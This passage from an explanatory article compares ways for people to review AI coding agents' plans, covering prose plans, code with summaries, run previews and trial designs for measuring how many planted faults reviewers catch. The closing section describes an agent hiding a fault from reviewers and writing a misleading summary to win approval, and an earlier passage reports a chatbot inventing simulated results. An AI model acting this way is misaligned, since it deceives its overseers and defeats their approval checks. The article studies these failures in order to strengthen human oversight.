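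The success rates are out of date, since GPT-3.5 is from the early years of chatbots. Yan and colleagues also tested the stronger GPT-4 with one participant, after replacing the tasks it solved unaided. That participant solved 30% of the SQL tasks and 50% of the Python tasks. Coding agents now routinely describe their changes, but they typically do so in the same conversation as the request, so their summaries can also repeat the request's wording. Researchers have begun to automate the user's comparison too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked models whether commit messages matched their diffs.

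### Translating or annotating each line

When a model writes the restatement, it can omit a condition. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed rules instead. Its system, STEPS, splits a database query into clauses and replaces each keyword and symbol with a set phrase. For example, `SELECT` becomes "Return" and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". STEPS then puts the sentences in the order the database will carry out the clauses.

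STEPS handles only queries that read data, though its designers think it would be easy to add rules for queries that change it. Similar rules for Python might translate the account plan like this:

1. Set the cut-off to 365 days before now.
2. Go through all the accounts, one at a time.
3. If an account's last login is blank or earlier than the cut-off, do steps 4 to 6.
4. Try to send a warning to the account's email address.
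5. If step 4 causes an error, ignore the error.
6. Delete the account.

The steps have to include blank dates and failed emails because the program contains code for them. They don't mention the missing waiting period because there is no line to translate, and they give no more information than the program does about the phone app and `delete_account`.

Fixed rules can also carry an ambiguity from the code into English. The earlier query about customers in France and Spain would become "country is France or country is Spain and last login is before 1 June 2025", which is as misleading as the SQL unless the rules show which conditions belong together.

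Two experiments compared step-by-step translations with two older tools, MISP and DIY. MISP asks users multiple-choice questions about the query. DIY explains the query in steps, but users can correct it only through drop-down menus. STEPS lets users rewrite any step in their own words, and a model then changes the matching part of the query. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) added links from the steps to the data and showed the results after each step. The table shows how many of the participants' finished tasks were correct.

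| Tool | STEPS experiment (24 people) | SQLucid experiment (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| MISP | 57% | 56% |
| DIY | 68% | 67% |
| STEPS or SQLucid | 86% | 85% |

In both experiments, people who had never used SQL did about as well with the new tool as experts. That is encouraging for managers, but the remaining errors are more worrying for approvals than they look. SQLucid's first query was wrong in about half the tasks. Assuming no participant broke a correct query, about three in ten of the wrong ones were still wrong when the participant called the task finished, yet participants rated their confidence in their queries at 6.4 out of 7.

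The gain may also come more from easier repairs than from better understanding. DIY had step-by-step explanations too, and *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that these did little by themselves. The study's 26 participants fixed 56% of the faulty queries they were given with DIY's explanations and 55% by editing the SQL directly. One weakness is that the researchers counted a task as direct editing whenever someone ignored the tool on offer. Still, the result agrees with the robot experiment by Siu and colleagues, where translating a formula into indented English didn't help people judge it. Easier repairs don't help a reviewer who only has to approve or reject a plan.

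A translation that omits nothing also gets longer with the program, so a 400-line plan could need several hundred sentences. In the chatbot group that Yan and colleagues studied, participants asked for a full explanation of the code in more than 85% of conversations, and half later complained that the explanations were too long or complex.

Google researchers let a model choose the sentences but tied each one to a place in the code. *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2024) proposes short statements that divide a program into sections, each placed directly above the lines it describes. In the faster of the paper's methods, software numbers the lines, the model returns each statement with a line number, and the software inserts it there. Because the model never copies out the program, it can't change the code by accident.

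In the account plan, one sentence of such an outline might sit here:

```python
    # Find accounts that nobody has used for a year.
    if account.last_login is None or account.last_login < cutoff:
```

The comment is wrong about both Chloe and Eve. A reviewer who knows Python can compare the comment with the condition without searching for the right line, and may notice that the comment has nothing corresponding to `is None`. A manager who doesn't know Python gains much less, but can still ask why `None` is there.

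Shi and colleagues had the people who supplied 30 Python functions rate the outlines. They rated 80% of the best model's outlines completely correct, 17% mostly correct and one incorrect. Five of the six raters also worked on the study. In a separate test, 30 professionals who check Android apps for malware rated 84% of outlines completely correct and the rest mostly correct, and 26 of them called outlines very or extremely helpful. Both tests measured opinions, so neither shows whether outlines help readers find more faults.

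A sentence linked to a line of code may not describe everything in that line. Google's outlines deliberately leave out detail. The malware version commented only on code that the model flagged as suspicious, so it left out comments on two functions that probably deserved them. When a plan needs approval, software should at least highlight every line that no sentence describes.

Other developers go further and keep prose and code in one document from the start. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents a language and tools for this, mainly to help coding agents find what they need, but leaves experiments to future work.

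### Showing what would change

A manager may find it easier to judge a list of customers than a list of steps. To produce one, a company runs the plan on a full copy of the database, with a stand-in for email, and then compares the copy before and after the run. The result can be far too long to read, so the order matters. Software can record which route each account took through the program and show the smallest groups first. The stand-in can report an error for any address that has bounced before. With invented numbers, the preview of the account plan might look like this:

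| Why the program deletes the account | Warning | Accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank login date | Failed | 3 | A new customer who mistyped their address |
| Blank login date | Sent | 41 | Chloe |
| Old login date | Failed | 96 | Dev |
| Old login date | Sent | 1,180 | Ben |

The groups come from the program's own conditions, so nobody had to predict that blank dates would cause trouble. But Eve is hidden among the 1,180 because the program treats her exactly like Ben. Finding her requires other data, such as recent activity in the phone app. Someone who knows the business should choose a few such checks, and the preview should start with any accounts that fail them.

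SQLucid offers something similar for queries. When a user clicks on a step, it builds a temporary query from that step and the ones before it, runs this on the whole database and shows the records that remain. Tian and colleagues compared versions of the tool in a second experiment with eight people:

| Version of SQLucid | Tasks finished, out of 8 | Finished tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
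| Written steps only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| Steps linked to the data | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| Steps with their results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| Steps with links and results | 6.4 | 84.3% |

Participants worked faster and felt more confident with the results in view, but their accuracy hardly changed. With eight people, a difference of two or three points doesn't show whether seeing the results affects accuracy. Extra confidence without extra accuracy would be a problem for someone who approves deletions.

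*SQLucid* uses the whole database because DIY showed results on a small sample, and people were confused when these didn't match the results on the full data. The sample lacked some of the relevant records. A sample of the customer database could also miss all three new customers with mistyped addresses.

Small examples can still be useful for teaching. In an experiment described in *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022), participants used example data to look for the errors in two SQL queries. All 64 said they would like to see such examples when learning SQL. However, the final experiment compared two kinds of example and had no group without examples, so it can't show how much examples help people find errors.

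The preview must come from actually running the code. In the chatbot group studied by Yan and colleagues, participants asked the model to simulate running the program in 31% of the SQL conversations and 39% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5 sometimes invented a final result that matched the expected answer, and these simulations often misled participants who relied on them. A newer model might simulate ten lines correctly, but there is no need to simulate code that the computer can run.

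Even a real run shows the database only as it was at that moment. The company can prevent surprises by saving the approved list and having the program delete only accounts that are on it and still meet the conditions. A customer who logs in after the approval then keeps their account, and no new accounts are added to the list.

### Explaining a run that went wrong

A trial run may also fail halfway, for example because the copy lacks a table. The reviewer then gets a log of steps and error messages. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested how well people understand such logs after a coding agent fails at a programming problem. The participants were ten software developers and ten people from product management, design and data annotation.

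Each participant saw one failure as a raw log, one as a log with an explanation from a chatbot of the participant's choice, and one with a structured report. To write the report, software first assigned the failure to a category, such as a misunderstood task or too many attempts without progress. It then drew a diagram of the agent's steps, explained the cause and recommended fixes.

| | Raw log | Log and chatbot explanation | Structured report |
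|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: score for finding the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Others: score for finding the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

The non-technical participants did better with the structured report than the developers did with the raw log. Even a chatbot's explanation nearly tripled their score. Managers may therefore not have to depend entirely on programmers to understand a failed trial run.

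The experiment is small, though, with each person seeing one failure in each form. The report combined a diagram, an explanation and recommendations, so the experiment can't show which part helped. The report also named the cause that participants then had to identify, so a high score may mean only that they had read it. Its accuracy therefore matters, and the software that assigned the categories was wrong in 6 of 32 cases. The paper's table lists one planning failure among the 32, but its discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%.

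The larger limitation for plan review is that all of these failures had already happened, so the participants knew something had gone wrong and were looking for the reason. Someone reviewing the account plan has no error message to start from, because the program deletes Chloe's account without producing one.

### Comparing two independent summaries

A second author can help to expose what the first one left out. The company gives the program, and the code of any functions it calls, to a different model or to a programmer. This second author doesn't see the agent's summary or the request, and so can't copy their wording. To make omissions visible, both authors answer the same questions, such as those that any review has to settle. If the agent has written only free prose, someone can sort its statements under the questions afterwards:

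| Question | Agent's summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts will the program delete? | Inactive accounts | Accounts with a blank login date or none in the last 365 days |
| What happens if a warning fails? | No answer | The program deletes the account anyway |
| How long do owners have to respond? | No answer | No time at all |
| Can the company restore an account? | No answer | Unknown without the code for `delete_account` |

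An empty cell is much easier to notice than a missing sentence. The second author must be free to answer "unknown", as in the last row, so the reviewer knows that someone still has to read the library's code.

IntelliExplain's results allow a rough estimate of how much a second summary could help. A restated SQL question missed the error about 48% of the time. If two restatements missed errors independently, both would miss the same one only about 23% of the time ($0.48 \times 0.48$). But some errors are hard for everyone to catch, and two models trained on similar text may overlook the same ones. If they always did, the second summary would add nothing. The true figure for two restatements of that quality is probably between 23% and 48%, and having a different company's model or a person write the second one should bring it closer to 23%.

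Google's malware test offers some evidence that disagreements between separate judgements are worth checking. Shi and colleagues used 40 functions that professionals had previously flagged as suspicious and 40 from popular apps that they assumed were harmless. The model disagreed with these labels six times. Three professionals assessed each function, and all three agreed with the model in four of the six cases. They had already seen the model's verdict, which may have swayed them. But for the two supposedly harmless functions, they had also given their own scores before seeing it, and the typical score matched the model's. These were ratings of suspicion, so the test doesn't show how many errors a second written summary would find.

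When the two summaries disagree, the reviewer knows which line of the program to check, though not which author is right. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two authors who both write "deletes the account" may have trusted the name of the function. A programmer could inspect the ten-line plan in a few minutes, plus the time to read `delete_account`, so it makes sense to have a person write the second summary when the deletions might be permanent. For a 400-line plan, a company might use a second model for most of the program and save the programmer's time for the lines that delete, send or pay.

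## Testing which form works for one's own reviewers

A company can't learn from published experiments which form suits its own mix of reviewers, who may be programmers with a good knowledge of the customer database or managers with five minutes between meetings. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that comes closer, in which developers will review an agent's code changes alone, with the original prompt, with a short summary, or with a full record of the agent's session. It won't include a prose plan for comparison, but a company can run its own trial using jobs its agents already do.

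### A trial with 24 reviewers

1. Collect 24 recent tasks. For each one, ask the agent for a prose plan and then for a program that carries it out. Check both and correct them until they are sound.
2. Make a faulty version of each task by planting one fault in the program, such as a condition that deletes accounts with blank login dates. If the prose plan contradicts the fault, change that sentence so that both forms stand for the same actions.
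3. Have the agent write a summary of every program, sound or faulty, with its usual instructions. Don't improve the summaries, because their omissions are part of what the trial measures.
4. Give each reviewer all 24 tasks in random order, with eight as prose plans, eight as code plans and eight as code plans with summaries. Four of each eight should be faulty. Choose the form and version of each task at random within those limits.
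5. Use the normal approval screen, instructions and time limits, but disconnect the "Approve" button so that nothing runs.
6. Record the decision, any fault the reviewer reports, the time taken, the reviewer's confidence from 1 to 5, and whether and for how long the code was open.

Each form then gets 96 reviews of faulty plans and 96 of sound ones. At ten minutes a plan, each reviewer spends four hours on the trial, so it makes sense to spread the reviews over several weeks. Nobody should see the same task twice, because someone who has found the blank-date fault in the program would look for it in the prose.

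The experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a useful model for this kind of trial. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, and 29 developers reviewed the programs with different kinds of help or none. Software recorded which files the developers opened and when. Without help, the developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems.

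Rotating the tasks between forms keeps easier tasks from favoring one form. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge an agent's answers using three kinds of display. People did best with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, but they did different tasks with each display, so the checklist may have had the easier ones.

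### Planting and scoring faults

The trial needs sound plans as well as faulty ones, because if every plan were faulty, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If only two of the 24 plans were faulty, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 92% of the time. With equal numbers of sound and faulty plans, either reviewer would score 50%. The company should still report the detection rate and the false alarms separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. When Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had a flowchart of the agent's steps, they judged 92% of the correct answers correctly, but only 39% of the wrong ones.

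The plans labeled sound must also be free of real problems. In Tufano's study, developers working without help reported about eight problems per program, although the programs contained an average of four planted ones, and some of the additional problems were real. If a reviewer rejects a "sound" plan for a good reason that nobody had anticipated, the company should correct its records instead of counting a false alarm. A pilot with a few people who won't take part in the trial can catch many such cases beforehand.

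Some faults in the trial should be omissions, such as a missing waiting period. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Seven errors got past every system, and all seven were missing information. People have trouble noticing omissions too, so a trial with only wrong numbers and names would probably make the reviewers look better than they are.

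The faults should also produce no obvious errors. Tufano and colleagues avoided bugs that crashed the program, because developers would normally catch those before asking for a review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of a coding agent's programs were wrong but passed their tests. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which seems to refer to the same experiment, the 36 participants were confident while missing such defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem.

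Scoring prose plans takes more care, because a plan can be faulty without containing a false statement. Suppose a manager approves "Delete accounts that have been inactive for a year," and the agent would go on to delete Chloe's day-old account. The trial should count that approval as a miss. Otherwise the vaguest plan would get the best score. A reviewer who asks what happens to people who have never logged in has found the fault, because the answer would expose it. A general request for more detail doesn't count as finding it.

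Reviewers should say where the problem is and why it matters, as they did in *DiscoveryAgent*'s (2026) experiment on research papers. Two people can then independently match each report to the planted fault. The two researchers who did this matching for Tufano's experiment disagreed on only three of 72 reviews.

The trial should record both whether reviewers detect a fault and whether they stop the plan, since a reviewer may write "check blank dates?" and then click "Approve". In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and recognised 44% of the planted errors, with false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the system was wrong, and 17% when it was right.

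### What to tell the reviewers

Instructions can matter more than the form of the plan. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked developers to review 160 lines of Java with two planted security weaknesses. One wrote passwords to an error log, and the other scrambled passwords with an outdated method.

| Instructions | Found the password log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
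| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review the code for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

If a company tells its reviewers to look for planted faults, it will learn how well they find faults when they expect them. Braz and colleagues told participants only that the study aimed to improve code review, and showed them the weaknesses afterwards. A company could announce that some plans over the coming months will be tests, without saying which or how many. It should also promise not to use individual results in performance reviews, or people will examine every plan with unusual care until the trial ends.

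Some managers won't finish their reviews. Tufano and colleagues assigned 120 reviews and got 96 back. If managers give up on the hardest code plans, the remaining reviews will make code look easier than it is, so the company should report how many reviews went unfinished for each form.

### The break-even rule

The trial directly measures how many faults people find in a code plan with a summary. But that rate depends on how many of them read the code, which may change when they get busier. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let $c$ be the detection rate when reviewers read the code, $m$ the rate when they read only the summary, and $p$ the rate for a prose plan. If a share $s$ of reviews rely on the summary alone, the detection rate for code with a summary is

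$$D = (1-s)c + sm = c - s(c-m)$$

Suppose reading the code works better than reading a prose plan, and reading a prose plan works better than reading only the summary, so that $c > p > m$. Code with a summary then finds more faults than prose if $c - s(c-m) > p$, which means

$$s < \frac{c-p}{c-m}$$

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Reviewers | $c$ | $p$ | $m$ | Code with a summary finds more faults if |
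|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who know the system | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Fewer than two thirds read only the summary |
| Programmers new to the system | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Fewer than one third read only the summary |
| Managers who don't program | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Never |

If half of the reviews rely on the summary, the experienced programmers find 45% of faults, compared with 40% in prose. The newer programmers find 37.5%, so they would do better with prose. For the managers, both $c$ and $m$ are below $p$, so no mixture of the two can exceed it, and urging them to open the code would make their results worse.

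Either $p$ or $m$ can be higher, since a detailed summary may well reveal more than a vague prose plan. If both $c$ and $m$ are higher than $p$, code with a summary is the better form no matter how many reviewers skip the code.

Some reviewers will read neither the code nor the summary, so they will find nothing. If their share is $u$, the rate falls to $(1-s-u)c + sm$. Using the experienced programmers' numbers, with 8% reading only the summary and 25% reading neither, the rate is about 43%. Those shares match the estimates for the developers Kumar and colleagues watched. If the prose rate $p$ comes from the trial, it needs no such correction, because it already includes people who approved the prose without reading it.

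To measure $m$ fairly, a company should hide the code in some randomly chosen reviews, because reviewers who choose to open it may simply be more careful than those who don't. The code-only reviews give a rough value for $c$, because a summary can change how people read the code. In Tufano's experiment, some developers started from a ChatGPT review that had identified an average of 42% of the planted problems. They still found a median of only 50%, the same as developers without it, and mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. A summary might narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way.

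The rule also assumes that an undetected fault does equal harm in both forms, but an agent following a prose plan might not commit the fault. The company can check this by having the agent carry out each faulty prose plan ten times on a copy of the data. If the agent commits the fault in half of the runs and reviewers miss 60% of the faults in prose, harm follows in 30% of the faulty tasks. If reviewers miss 40% of the faults in code, harm follows in all 40%. Prose would then be safer, even though reviewers find fewer faults in it. The agent should also carry out the sound prose plans, since it may add mistakes of its own.

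False alarms can also change the decision. Suppose reviewers check 100 plans, four of them faulty. They catch 60% of the faulty plans when the plans are in code and 40% when they are in prose, but they also wrongly reject 30% of the sound plans in code and only 10% in prose. With code, they would catch 0.8 more faulty plans on average and reject about 19 more sound ones. That might be worth it for plans that delete accounts, but not for plans that rename files.

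### How many reviews the trial needs

A difference between two forms can be luck. Researchers commonly choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. For two detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, a standard formula, also found in the *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator*, gives the number of reviews needed for each form:

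$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For 60% against 40%, the numerator is about 3.88 and the denominator is 0.04, so $n$ is 97. A table from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, gives 99. Only reviews of faulty plans count towards $n$, because a sound plan has no fault to find.

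| Detection rates to tell apart | Reviews of faulty plans needed per form |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,534 |

A trial with 24 reviewers, which gives 96 such reviews per form, is about the right size to distinguish a 40% detection rate from a 60% one. A trial with six reviewers could reliably detect only a very large difference. The last row poses a problem for the break-even rule. If half of the experienced programmers read only the summary, they find 45% of faults instead of 40%, and almost no company could collect enough reviews to confirm that difference. When the difference is that small, time and false alarms are better reasons to choose a form.

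The company should also decide in advance which two forms it most wants to compare. If it tests all three pairs, it has three chances of being misled by luck, and a simple correction for this raises the required sample size from 97 to 130.

### Several reviews from the same person

The formula treats all reviews as independent, as if 97 different people had each reviewed one faulty plan. But reviews by the same person tend to be alike, because some people are more careful than others and find more faults. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity. It is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person's results are all the same.

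If each reviewer used only one form and saw $k$ faulty plans, the number of reviews needed would grow by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With 12 faulty plans per reviewer and an invented $\rho$ of 0.2, the factor is 3.2, so each form would need 311 reviews from 26 people.

The rotating design avoids most of this increase in the number of reviews needed. Everyone uses all three forms, so a careful reviewer raises all three rates and the differences between them stay about the same. If everyone gained equally from the better form, the number required would fall to about $97(1-\rho)$, or 78 reviews. But that is unlikely, since a programmer may do much better with code and a manager much worse. A company with both should analyse them separately, which requires enough reviewers in each group.

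If the company planted only three faults and showed them to every reviewer, it would learn a lot about those three but little about faults in general. Adding tasks is therefore often more useful than adding reviews of the same tasks.

Reviewers also carry what they learn from one plan to the next. Someone who finds a blank-date fault in Monday's code plan may check for one in Tuesday's prose plan. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) surveyed 67 experiments in which people tried several methods in turn, and found that only about 3% included this carryover effect in the analysis. Randomizing the order spreads the effect across the forms. It also helps to vary the faults and keep the results from reviewers until the end.

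A statistical model can account for similarities between reviews, but it should first be tested on simulated data with a known answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error. In the raw results, people who had to identify a plan's hidden assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, and accuracy was lower on faulty plans. Both results were reversed in the model that accounted for repeated reviews. The adjustment may have caused the reversal, but so could a model that mistakenly counted wrong answers as right.

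### Rare and concealed faults

Half of the plans in the trial are faulty, but in ordinary work only one in a hundred may be, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for objects in pictures. They missed 7% of the objects when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

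The trial's detection rates are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday use, although reviewing a plan differs from searching a picture, and a hidden fault in a program has no suspicious shape. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms in baggage screening also fall when targets are rare, which suggests that people become less willing to say that something is wrong.

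The comparison between forms may still hold if the rarity of flawed plans lowers all the detection rates by a similar amount. But after months of sound plans, reviewers may also stop opening the code, which would lower detection more for code with a summary than for prose. The company should therefore take $s$ from its ordinary approval records and only the detection rates from the trial.

A team could make the trial more realistic by making only one in every fifty plans faulty, but it would then need 4,850 reviews per form to get 97 reviews of faulty plans. Occasional tests are more practical as a way to keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that short bursts of frequent targets, followed by feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets but also led them to raise more false alarms.

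Deliberately concealed faults are harder to test for. The people who plant faults for a trial choose mistakes that an honest agent might make, and the agent writing the summaries isn't trying to hide them. An agent trying to get a harmful plan approved could put the fault where reviewers rarely look and answer their usual questions in the summary. Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model whose wrong solutions became harder for people to recognise.

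A company can include some of this by asking another model, or a security specialist, to hide a fault and write a convincing summary. If reviewers catch all 20 faults planted this way, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to attempts of the same kind and quality. A more capable model might use a trick that nobody planting the faults had thought of.
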